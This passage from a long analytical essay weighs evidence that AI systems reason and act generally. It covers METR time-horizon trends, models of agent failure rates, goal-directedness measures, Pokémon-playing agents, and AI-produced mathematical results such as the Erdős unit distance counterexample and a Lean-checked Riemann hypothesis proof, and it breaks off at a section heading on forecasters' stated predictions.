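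The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate, although forecasters have attached bets and deadlines to particular horizons. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in its enlarged test and estimated the rest. In a later research note, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by more than 10%. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that has not been tested.

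Tasks that take people longer aren't always harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take a human 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

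#### What the trend says about a fixed range

The trend counts against the strictest version of the fixed-range argument. If every extra hour of range multiplied the necessary computing by the same factor, the range would have grown by about the same number of hours each year, because developers have increased their computing roughly exponentially. Instead, the range itself has grown exponentially. METR found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and every four months or slightly more in its later data. It grew about 180-fold between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, which were released just under three years apart. Even excluding the easy progress up to 30 minutes, the rise from there to 12 hours is 24-fold.

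A defender of the argument could reply that developers greatly increased reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, starting from a small base. Spending on this training may have grown much faster than total computing. If so, progress should slow once this training takes up a large share of the budget. Outsiders would need the developers' training costs to test this.

### Whether the failure rate falls during a task

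The shape of the success curve could say more about agency than the horizon does. The simplest model, which the philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025, gives an agent the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. Its chance of success then halves with each additional horizon's worth of work:

success = 2^(−t ÷ h)

where t is the length of the task and h the 50% horizon. With h = 8 hours, an agent completes a 2-hour task 2^(−0.25) = 84% of the time. To find its 80% horizon, set success to 0.8 and solve for t:

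t = 8 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.8) ≈ 2.6 hours

A 99% success rate would limit the task to about 7 minutes, so an agent with an 8-hour horizon may still be too unreliable for an hour of unsupervised work.

Suppose an agent makes e potentially fatal errors per hour and repairs a fraction r of them in time. Its failure rate is e × (1 − r), so raising r from 90% to 95% halves the failure rate and doubles the horizon. This is one way small gains in a general habit, such as correcting errors, could make horizons grow rapidly.

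An agent that always repairs the same share of its errors has a low but constant failure rate. A rate that falls during a task would suggest that the agent gets better at recovering as it works, perhaps because it has written tests that catch later mistakes or learned how an unfamiliar program fits together. Under the fixed-range argument, the rate should rise instead, because the task moves further from the agent's templates with every hour.

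As a rough comparison, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists GPT-5's 80% horizon as 25 minutes, while a constant failure rate would predict 44 minutes. The table compares the constant-rate model with a logistic curve through GPT-5's two measured horizons.

| Task length | Success at a constant failure rate | Success on the logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 93% | 86% |
| 25 minutes | 88% | 80% |
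| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours 34 minutes | 25% | 36% |
| 8 hours | 9% | 26% |

GPT-5 fails more often on short tasks than the constant-rate model predicts and, according to the curve, much less often on long ones. Taken at face value, this means its failure rate falls as a task goes on, as it would if the agent got better at recovering from errors.

But a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same curve. For example, an agent could have a 1-hour horizon on half of all tasks and a 16-hour horizon on the other half, with a constant failure rate on each kind. It would fail 27% of 1-hour tasks. Its success rate on 9-hour tasks, however, would be less than 5% lower in relative terms than on 8-hour tasks, because nearly all its successes at those lengths would come from the easier kind. Its hourly failure rate would seem to fall as tasks got longer, even though the agent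 never got better at recovering.

METR's repeated attempts show that tasks of similar length vary widely in difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six attempts on about a third, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task of a given length were equally hard, an agent with GPT-5's horizon would succeed in all six attempts on at most about 7% of these tasks and fail in all six on at most about 5%. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes is also shaky because it lies in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that length hardly affects difficulty.

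The published curves show neither that agents recover better as a task goes on nor the rising failure rate that a fixed range would predict. To test this directly, researchers could plant the same kind of error in the first hour of some runs of a long task and the fifth hour of others, then record how often the agent finds and repairs it. A control group of people would show how much harder late errors are for anyone to find.

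### Tidy tasks and ordinary work

Ruthenis's main objection to METR's test was that its tasks were too clean. In a tidy environment, the correct solution may also be the easiest course, so an agent has few chances to drift from its goal. METR acknowledges that its tasks are self-contained, define success clearly and are scored automatically. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole rather than by automatic tests. METR also compares agents with people who know little about the project, such as new hires, rather than with experienced employees.

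*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 2026) reports results from longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises some of the results. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. This fits the general-habits view, which predicts that models will improve on work that is hard to check, but more slowly than on work that is easy to check.

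Developers' own records show a similar gap. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) measured how well agents did the company's actual work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks on their own. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model.

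The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. For the best models of early September, the extrapolation gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times the roughly 12 minutes that OpenAI's data suggested. Naam also found that the horizon in OpenAI's data had grown much more slowly since June than the extrapolation implied.

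The factor of 133 probably exaggerates the gap. The 26.7 hours is an estimate that Naam derived from a general index of benchmark scores. Real research also includes tasks nobody could complete. If 15% of assignments are impossible, an agent must finish 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which pushes its 80% horizon down to very short tasks. The 50% horizon is less sensitive to this. Completing 46% of tasks that take about three hours implies a 50% horizon of a little under three hours, which is still far below what METR's chart would suggest for these models.

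Much of the measured progress is therefore on work with a clear target. That fits Ruthenis's prediction that reinforcement learning would not generalise well beyond domains with easy verification. But it doesn't show that the agents lose track of their goals. They may instead fail because an employee's request relied on knowledge they didn't have, in which case a new hire would fail too.

### Measuring goal-directedness directly

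A time horizon mixes ability with the use an agent makes of it. Two research teams have tried to measure the second part separately.

Matt MacDermott, James Fox, Francesco Belardinelli and Tom Everitt proposed a formal measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). They start from an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's, that a system has a goal to the extent that assuming the goal helps us predict what the system does. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares two predictions. One treats all n available actions as equally likely. The other comes from an imaginary agent that favours actions with a higher expected value for the goal but sometimes errs. For a single decision,

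MEG = the average of [log₂ P(action taken) − log₂(1 ÷ n)]

where P is the probability that the imaginary agent would take the same action, with its error rate set to give the best possible predictions. For a series of decisions, the terms add up.

Take a mouse that must go left or right, with cheese placed on either side at random. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the goal predicts every move and MEG is 1 bit, the highest possible score for a choice between two actions. If it finds the cheese 90% of the time, MEG is

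0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 + 1 ≈ 0.53 bits

A mouse that always goes left scores 0 for the goal of getting cheese, even though its moves are perfectly predictable, because knowing where the cheese is doesn't help predict them.

MacDermott and colleagues proved that the score is zero whenever a system's actions cannot affect the goal. In small grid worlds, the score fell as they made an agent act more randomly. It also fell when they made the goal easier to reach, because many routes then served the goal equally well.

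MEG doesn't measure understanding. A thermostat that switches the heating on when a room is cold and off when it is warm would score the full 1 bit, and so would a table listing the right response to each temperature. MEG also requires a model of how every action affects the goal, which nobody has for an agent doing a week of office work.

Everitt and colleagues took a more practical approach in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). They gave models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic tasks with blocks that required gathering information, thinking hard and carrying out a plan. They also tested the component skills separately, to estimate how well each model would do if it made full use of them. Goal-directedness is then roughly

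(actual score − score of random actions) ÷ (score with full use of its skills − score of random actions)

Suppose random actions would earn 20 points and a model's measured skills should earn it 80. If it earns 65, it has gained 45 of the 60 points its skills should add over random actions, so its goal-directedness is 0.75. A weak model that does everything it can scores higher than a strong one that measures a block once when it could have measured it ten times.

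Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness. Their scores were fairly consistent across tasks and differed from their scores for plain performance, which suggests that goal-directedness is a separate property. Prompts that encouraged the models to try harder made only a moderate difference. The tasks were short, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Using the same method on day-long tasks would help settle the argument with Ruthenis, since it could show whether agents fail because they lack a skill or because they stop using the skills they have.

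### Pokémon as an open setting

The original Pokémon games have no time limit and take a typical person a few dozen hours to finish. A player must cross a large map, win battles and remember unfinished errands. From early 2025, viewers could watch LLMs attempt this live and see the loops that Ruthenis described.

Anthropic connected Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Pokémon Red in February 2025. The software supplied screenshots, some data from the game's memory, and a tool for walking to a chosen spot. It also gave the model a place to keep notes, because the game's history was much too long for the model's input. Anthropic reported that Claude won three of the game's eight badges, whereas an earlier model had failed to leave the starting house. On the public stream, Claude spent more than three days in one cave.

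Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue that May, after about 800 hours. An independent engineer had given it a text map of the places it had visited and separate copies of the model for finding routes and solving boulder puzzles. The engineer kept improving the software during the run, so Gemini got unstuck partly with a person's help. A second run with the software held fixed took about half as long. The gap between Claude's three badges and Gemini's finished game is weak evidence of which model was the better agent, because their software was so different.

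Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes two failures when the model played Pokémon Blue. Once its input grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the model tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. This fits the idea that it can hold to a goal only over a limited range, though better notes might have extended that range. The model also spent time looking for a cup of tea that players need in a later remake but that doesn't exist in Pokémon Blue, which is a clear case of pattern-matching.

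Later models improved quickly. In August 2025, GPT-5 finished Pokémon Red in about 6,500 steps, while OpenAI's o3 had needed about 18,000 on the same project. Later that year, Gemini 3 Pro finished Pokémon Crystal, a sequel. These results count against the claim that game-playing agents escape loops only by accident, since an agent relying on luck would not finish in about a third of the steps its predecessor needed. They are weaker evidence about unfamiliar goals, because the web is full of Pokémon walkthroughs. Astra finished the ARC-AGI-3 games efficiently without that help, but each of those games is far shorter than Pokémon.

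### Choosing which experiment to run

Agency includes choosing actions for the information they are likely to reveal. METR noticed weaknesses in this ability in June, when Mythos 5 worked on an open-ended research task and made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested this kind of judgement separately from programming skill. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, the model designed experiments and drew conclusions from the results, while a fixed coding agent did the programming. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts, measured by the experimental computing needed for comparable progress. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, which implies that the best models at that time needed roughly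 four times as much computing as the experts.

A system that only repeated standard experiments would be unlikely to beat the best of 24 specialists, unless those experiments happened to suit all eight tasks. Developers also have strong reasons to train their models on AI research, so the result may not carry over to choosing experiments in chemistry. The system was also given a goal for each task. Deciding which of a hundred possible projects deserves a year of work is a different judgement, and people at OpenAI were still making it in September.

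### Learning that lasts after deployment

An LLM's weights normally stay the same after release, even as people use it. The model can learn from its input, but that learning disappears when the conversation ends unless software saves it. Some researchers therefore propose continual learning, the ability to keep improving from experience while in use, as a sign of progress towards AGI.

One participant in the discussion of Ruthenis's post compared an LLM to a human genius with severe amnesia and little ability to stay organised, who would be almost useless at most jobs. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a similar case in 2025. He imagined saxophone lessons in which the teacher sends each student away at the first mistake and writes instructions for the next, and no set of notes would let a beginner play well. Another participant in the discussion of Ruthenis's post said that building a company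 or a large program depends on hundreds of connected facts that aren't on the internet, which a worker absorbs over months but an LLM must fit into its input. This difference may explain part of the gap between METR's tasks, which need little background, and real work at OpenAI.

People with amnesia can still understand what they read and pursue a goal for as long as they keep it in mind, so lasting memory isn't necessary for understanding or for agency over short periods. Notes and saved files may be enough for many jobs. Astra, for example, did far better on ARC-AGI-3 when the software preserved its hidden reasoning, though its weights stayed the same. Developers can also train the next model on what thousands of copies of the last one encountered, which no human workforce can do.

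Much of this disagreement is about how a system learns. The definition of AGI requires a system to learn new kinds of work, but it doesn't require its weights to change. Fixed weights make no practical difference if an agent with a good filing system improves at a job as quickly as a new employee does, but they do matter if the filing system lets it store facts without ever acquiring a skill.

Retaining information is weak evidence by itself, since any database does it. Researchers could give an agent a few weeks of work at a company whose methods are new to it, then test it on new cases that call for those methods. Comparing it with a second copy whose memory is wiped each evening would show how much of its improvement came from experience, and comparing it with new employees doing the same work would show how much improvement to expect. If the first copy improved about as fast as the employees,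 including on cases unlike any in its notes, a fixed stock of templates would be a poor explanation for its improvement.

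## New results in mathematics and science

LOOK-UP can return only what someone has put in its table, so it could never answer a question that nobody has answered. People therefore long treated discovery as the decisive sign of understanding. As late as 2025, this test seemed to favour the sceptics. People who followed AI were still asking whether an LLM had produced a single novel insight, and Dwarkesh Patel found the lack of examples puzzling in systems that had memorised so much.

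AI can now clearly produce new results in mathematics. *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 took a few hours to solve a combinatorics problem that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had worked on for several weeks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists later results, including a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down when an outside force pushes the fluid. An OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős in May. A mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, and another OpenAI result disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture on 4 December.

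Newness alone is weak evidence of understanding, though. A calculator that multiplies two random 50-digit numbers almost certainly displays a product nobody has seen before. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, produced many that nobody had known. *Dumbo Could Already Fly* argues that the Erdős result differed in kind from these because it was important and verifiably true, people had tried and failed to find it, and the developers hadn't built the model for that problem.

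Even a result that meets all these conditions may owe more to people than the headline suggests. Four questions help to judge any particular case:

- Who chose the problem? Finding one that is both important and within reach is a large part of research. If a developer tries a model on hundreds of problems, the failures are evidence too.
- Who supplied the method? An expert who suggests an approach and steers the model away from dead ends has done some of the work.
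- How did people check the result? A long argument that was right at the first attempt is better evidence about the model than one that emerged from thousands of attempts and an automatic checker.
- Did the result introduce a concept that others now use?

### Erdős's unit distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs of points, among n points in a plane, can be distance 1 apart. A row of evenly spaced points has n − 1 such pairs, and a large square grid has about 2n. Erdős saw that a grid can give more pairs if it is shrunk so that a longer distance between its points becomes 1. Before shrinking, a point well inside the grid has 4 neighbours at distance 1, 8 at √5, 16 at √65 and 32 at √1105. Each pair involves two points, so choosing √1105 gives about 16n pairs.

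The doublings come from prime numbers that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, since 65 is 5 × 13 and 1105 is 5 × 13 × 17. But bringing in another prime p also requires a grid with about p times as many points. The number of neighbours per point therefore grows roughly as

n^(log 2 ÷ log p)

where p is the typical size of the primes in use. The exponent is 0.43 for primes around 5 and 0.15 for primes around 101, and it sinks towards zero as the small primes run out. Erdős conjectured that every arrangement has this weakness, so that no fixed exponent above zero can survive as n grows.

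OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that an internal model had found arrangements of n points with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, for a fixed δ above zero and infinitely many values of n. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, showed that δ can be 0.014. The extra factor n^0.014 reaches 10 only when there are about 10⁷¹ points, but with enough points the new arrangements have more pairs than any of Erdős's grids.

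#### How the counterexample works

The clearest account is *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), by nine mathematicians who checked and simplified the proof. It begins by treating each grid point as a number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Among these numbers, 5 is not prime, because it equals (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i) ÷ 5, a step of 0.6 across and 0.8 up, whose length is exactly 1. Every prime that splits in two like this gives a choice between its factors, and combining these choices produces many different steps of length 1.

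Erdős kept this number system and brought in more primes. The OpenAI model instead kept a fixed set of primes and moved to larger and larger number systems. In a suitable system, a prime such as 101 splits into a great many factors that come in pairs, and each pair offers another choice. Because the prime itself never gets bigger, each extra pair multiplies the number of neighbours by one fixed amount and the number of points by another. In simplified form, a system with f pairs gives A^f points with about B^f neighbours each, so that

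neighbours per point = n^(log B ÷ log A)

The exponent no longer depends on f. If A were 1,000 and B were 2, it would be 0.1 whether there were ten pairs or ten million.

Two obstacles remain. The first is that larger number systems also bring losses that could cancel the gain, but Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had shown in the 1960s how to build an infinite tower of systems in which these losses stay limited. The second is that the points lie in a space of many dimensions instead of a plane. In the systems the model used, each coordinate is a complex number, which is a point in a plane, and a step of length 1 in one coordinate has length 1 in all of them. Keeping one coordinate and discarding the rest therefore puts the points in a plane and preserves the steps of length 1.

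#### A new combination

Nearly every ingredient already existed. Number theorists knew the towers well, and Hendrik Lenstra had used them to construct codes. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar counting argument for another purpose. Alon and colleagues identify the growing number systems as the novel ingredient. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming".

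Experts had still missed this combination for 80 years. According to Thomas Bloom, one of the nine, a person would have needed time to spend on the problem, a serious wish to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, faith that other number systems were worth exploring, and enough knowledge of the relevant theory to see that the right ones exist. Sawin also points out that in any single number system, however large, the natural version of the method gives exactly Erdős's old bound, so nothing suggests that a sequence of ever larger systems would do better. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using number systems of limited size. He thought of using larger ones but found them intimidating and hard to reason about.

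Melanie Matchett Wood thinks a group of experts like the nine would have found the counterexample in about the time they spent studying it, if anyone had asked them to look for one. On that view, the model's advantage came largely from where it directed its effort. It spent most of its recorded reasoning trying to disprove the conjecture, moved quickly through ideas from many fields, and worked methodically once it reached the right one.

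Timothy Gowers suggests a way to measure how much insight such a discovery takes. Suppose an expert needs hints totalling k bits to reconstruct a proof, and then needs time t to work it out. Someone without the hints could try all of them in turn, so the difficulty is roughly

2^k + t

Ten bits of hints mean 1,024 possibilities, which an AI system can work through, whereas 40 bits mean about a trillion. Gowers guesses that the hints for this proof are fairly short, beginning with "look for a counterexample". Larry Guth and Nets Katz's 2010s proof of a related Erdős conjecture would need much longer hints, because it used several surprising ideas. Gowers would still have recommended the AI's result to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading mathematics journal, without hesitation.

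A later experiment supports the view that a strong model could find the idea. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system that ran Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same problem without internet access. Over 15 rounds of exploration, the system carried forward partial results and failed attempts, then produced a 22-page draft with the same central design. If the model's training data ended before May, OpenAI's result was probably not due to a single lucky run. However, the researchers knew that a counterexample existed, which may have made them more willing to persist.

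OpenAI tested its model on a list of Erdős problems supplied by people. The model came up with the method of the proof, and outside mathematicians checked it. According to Alon and colleagues, the model generated the mathematics in one go, and people later used OpenAI's coding assistant to improve the presentation. OpenAI adds that it had neither trained the model specifically for mathematics nor given it software for searching through proof strategies. One false step could invalidate an argument of this length, so a system that only imitated the look of number theory would be very unlikely to write a correct one. The result is therefore strong evidence that the model tracks what makes such steps valid. It shows less about how reliable AI systems are, because, as Wood points out, they have also offered many false proofs.

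### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function, a formula closely tied to the prime numbers. He thought it very probable that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all the points where the function equals zero lie on a single line. If true, this claim, now called the Riemann hypothesis, would keep the primes close to their expected distribution. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis would mean that a standard estimate of this number is wrong by at most about 1.1 million.

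On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis and of a more general version. At dinner the evening before, someone had asked whether an AI proof was still several years away, Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. The written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so instead of an ordinary paper Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check that every step of a proof follows from earlier ones. This was probably more Lean than people had ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

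Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports an independent check that finished the next day. All 175,187 files compiled, the theorems used no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones, and a second, separately written checker found no errors. Mathematicians also confirmed that the formal statement matches what people mean by the Riemann hypothesis, which no proof-checker can establish on its own.

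Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Alpöge used his own expertise to guide repeated attempts with Claude, whereas almost all of the 377 results that OpenAI released on 6 October came from a simple prompt. According to his account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end.

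The Riemann proof is therefore a greater achievement than the Erdős counterexample but harder to use as evidence about a model working alone. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the credit belongs to Claude and how much to Alpöge, but experts had worked on the hypothesis for 167 years, so Claude's share must have been large unless Alpöge was already close to a proof. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that keeps the zeros within a fixed distance of the line, is a better comparison for a model's unaided ability. OpenAI's October release included two proofs of it. Human experts have since analyzed the result, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), and one mathematician called its implications "staggering".

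Nobody yet knows whether the full proof contains a new concept. Number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that it draws on nearly all the number theory of the past 50 years. This suggests that it recombines known ideas on an enormous scale, but a proof that long could also contain new ones. Rubinstein has been writing a readable guide with the help of three AI systems. The 265-page version of 22 November reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical terms but does not prove them. Researchers could also search the Lean files for the best candidates for new concepts, which would be definitions that thousands of later steps rely on and that match nothing in the literature.

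### Exotic spheres in four dimensions

The surface of a ball is a two-dimensional sphere, and spheres also exist in higher dimensions. According to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, any space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly, without creases. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by constructing "exotic" spheres that match the ordinary one continuously but not smoothly. The proof checker Lean has verified the main result.

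As with the Erdős problem, the answer is a counterexample, but here trying many constructions would not have been enough. Mathematicians had proposed possible exotic spheres for decades but lacked a way to show that any of them differed from the ordinary sphere. If the model's way of telling them apart works for other four-dimensional spaces, topologists will probably adopt it, and it could become the clearest example of an AI-made concept. The disproof dates from 4 December, so it is too soon to know.

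### Record curves and physics calculations

Other results are new and useful but owe their central method to people. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form

y² = x³ + ax + b

and its rank is the number of independent starting points needed to generate all its solutions in fractions. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit, so mathematicians compete to find curves with high ones. Noam Elkies reached 28 in 2006. In 2019 Zev Klagsbrun persuaded him to resume the search by offering computing power and fast code, according to Quanta Magazine, and the record rose to 29 in 2024.

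In September 2026, Alpöge and the cryptographer Ava Howell used an internal version of Claude to find curves of rank at least 30 and 31 within a few days, as Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*. Both researchers know the field well, but their prompt was fairly simple. A month later, Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li took the record back with a curve of rank at least 32. The record page, *Rank ≥ 32* (2026), lists 32 points on the curve. Anyone can verify the claim by checking that the points satisfy the equation and are independent.

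Quanta Magazine reported in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* that AI-assisted searches raised the record rank of an elliptic curve from 29 to 32, using a technique Elkies pioneered in 2006. The technique starts from a surface that one can slice into infinitely many elliptic curves, nearly all of high rank, and searches for slices of even higher rank. The AI's contribution resembles Klagsbrun's in 2019. Running such a search well takes skill, but a higher record is little evidence of whether a system could have invented the technique.

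Research calculations in physics test something in between. Shalyt and colleagues note that LLMs have found formulas for scattering amplitudes, which physicists use to calculate how likely each outcome of a particle collision is. Such a formula can be new and useful without requiring a new concept, and someone has usually already turned an interesting question into one with a definite answer.

A model's disagreements with experts could reveal more about its understanding than its correct answers do. If a model differed from a physicist's solution exactly where the solution was wrong, it would probably be doing more than imitating how physicists work through problems.

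The table applies the four questions to these cases.

| Result | Source of the problem | Source of the method | Check | New concept in use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance counterexample | Erdős, 1946 | The model | Mathematicians read the proof | No, a new use of existing ones |
| Riemann hypothesis | Riemann, 1859 | Alpöge and Claude together | Lean | Unknown until people can read it |
| Exotic four-dimensional spheres | A famous conjecture | The model | Lean, for the main result | Too early to tell |
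| Curves of rank 30 and 31 | A long-running record | Elkies, 2006 | Direct calculation | No |

### New concepts or new combinations

The last column matters most to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who proposed the angular momentum experiment. He would expect AGI substantially sooner if a model produced new concepts as good as a human scientist's, at a similar rate, in a field that needs them. A single useful definition would not be enough, because a short script could print thousands of definitions of the form "a space in which every subset with property P also has property Q", and some would be new and useful. He would have been impressed if an LLM had invented a standard way of defining curvature before any person did.

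His standard covers both rate and quality. AI systems solve problems at a far higher rate than people do, and no human mathematician releases 377 results in a day, but the systems have not yet shown the quality he asks for. Shalyt and colleagues sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new laws and new mathematical frameworks. They give AI examples of the first two but put only a question mark beside the third. They judge a framework by whether it compresses more phenomena into a simpler structure. One could apply the same test in mathematics by adding an AI-made definition to a library of proofs and measuring how much shorter the other proofs become.

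Others in the same discussion thought this was the wrong standard. One, who saw creativity mostly as recombination, argued that exceptional people are faster, have better building blocks and search more efficiently for useful combinations. On this view, current models lack only persistence and the habit of noticing when their work has become superficial. The Erdős result fits this account well. Similarly, in Hulick's *How AI solved an open math problem*, Bubeck praises the models' skill at combining existing things, and Bloom praises their ability to explore a thousand dead ends to find one missed connection.

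Benson-Tilsen replies that differences between clever and ordinary people reveal little about what intelligence is. In his view, almost all of it is present in a child, who has to build an entire picture of the world. This is a fair point about where to look for intelligence, but it makes his standard odd because, as with Hassabis's test, a system could fail it and still match a capable person. Very few people ever introduce a concept that a field adopts. Another participant noted that powerful new concepts are rare and spread slowly, and concluded that skilled use of existing ones might be enough for abilities far beyond ours.

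The disagreement is partly about degree. Riemann's zeta function extended a formula that Leonhard Euler had studied, and the number systems in the Erdős proof extend the grid. A combination becomes a concept when people start using it as a single piece in further work, which may take years. Benson-Tilsen has changed his view slightly and now finds it plausible that AI will form some partial concepts, especially where feedback is quick. He would still be surprised if it formed many that were as interesting and useful as those people produce. Gowers guesses that AI will soon be good at building theories, framing definitions and asking interesting questions, but Jeannot regards its capacity for conceptual shifts as unproven.

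### Human understanding and the machine's own

In September 2026, winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, accepted in a statement that AI can now solve major problems, but said that solving a problem is only a proxy for understanding.

For centuries, proving a deep theorem worked as a proxy for human understanding, because a person could hardly do it without learning why the theorem was true and being able to teach others. That link fails for the claimed Riemann proof. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, points out that the checks establish the result without explaining it. Alpöge wrote that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it.

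None of this shows that the machine lacks understanding. Jeannot compares AI-made theories to the moves of chess engines. Grandmasters can't always explain these moves but trust them because the engines win, so the gap in understanding is the grandmasters'. Readable proofs don't show that the machine understands either, since a proof found through a lucky combination of ideas may also be short and clear. Accepting everything in the medallists' statement therefore gives a forecaster no reason to expect AI to discover less, or to think that it understands less.

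If understanding means grasping how things depend on one another, one more direct test is to ask what happens to a proof when the problem changes. Sawin did this with the Erdős counterexample when he considered the unit distance problem in three dimensions and the related problem of how few different distances n points can have. He met serious obstacles in both. In the second problem, a prime of size 101 improves the count by a factor of only about 1.01, compared with at least 2 in the original.

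A model that understood its own proof should be able to predict these obstacles and see which parts of the proof are unnecessary. The OpenAI model's original proof balanced a large set of primes against the losses of each number system, and Sawin noticed after reading it that a single prime was enough. This is weak evidence against the model, because people's first proofs are often clumsy too. Researchers could give the model its original proof in a fresh session, ask it to simplify the argument and say where it would fail, and compare its answers with those of mathematicians seeing the proof for the first time. They would need a version of the model trained before Sawin published his remarks.

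## Predictions written down in advance, and how they have fared

Forecasters who explain a result after seeing it can nearly always make it fit their earlier views. This is harder if they wrote down beforehand what would change their minds, because others can check whether it happened and whether their views changed.

A statement of this kind also has a cost when nothing happens, because a person's present probability must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later:

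P(H) = P(sign) × P(H | sign) + P(no sign) × P(H | no sign)

Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 20% chance that LLMs will lead to AGI by 2030, would raise that to 75% on seeing a certain sign, and thinks the sign has a 10% chance of appearing this year. If the year passes without it, the sceptic should lower the estimate to about 14%. Sceptics who name a demanding sign can therefore claim only a little support from each year without it.

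### Why generality matters to timelines

The essay *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, from mid-2024, defines general reasoning as careful step-by-step thought that also works in new situations. If LLMs can't reason this way, and greater scale and added tools won't fix that, AGI needs at least one more breakthrough, and nobody can predict its date from past trends. If LLMs can reason this way, it becomes much more plausible that AI will do an AI researcher's job by 2027, as former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in his essay series *Situational Awareness*.

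Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of AGI by 2030 is 40% if LLMs can reason generally and 10% if they can't. A forecaster who thinks both equally likely should say 25%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of general reasoning would raise that to 34%, and certainty that LLMs can reason generally would raise it only to 40%.

The 10% is not zero because AGI could arrive by another route. One reader of the essay expected LLMs to help find a better design, which would then become AGI. Another pointed out that if LLMs lack some key ingredient, a smaller system that has it might overtake them sooner than the trend suggests. So if LLMs lack generality, AGI would probably arrive later, but the date would also be more uncertain.

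The essay also gave probabilities, including a 10% chance that LLMs on their own would reach 85% on the first ARC test before systems that combine an LLM with other programs. About six months later, o3 passed that mark, although it used far more computing power than the contest allowed. By then, the essay's author had moved towards thinking that LLMs can reason generally, because of o1-preview's results on disguised planning problems.

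### What sceptics said would change their minds

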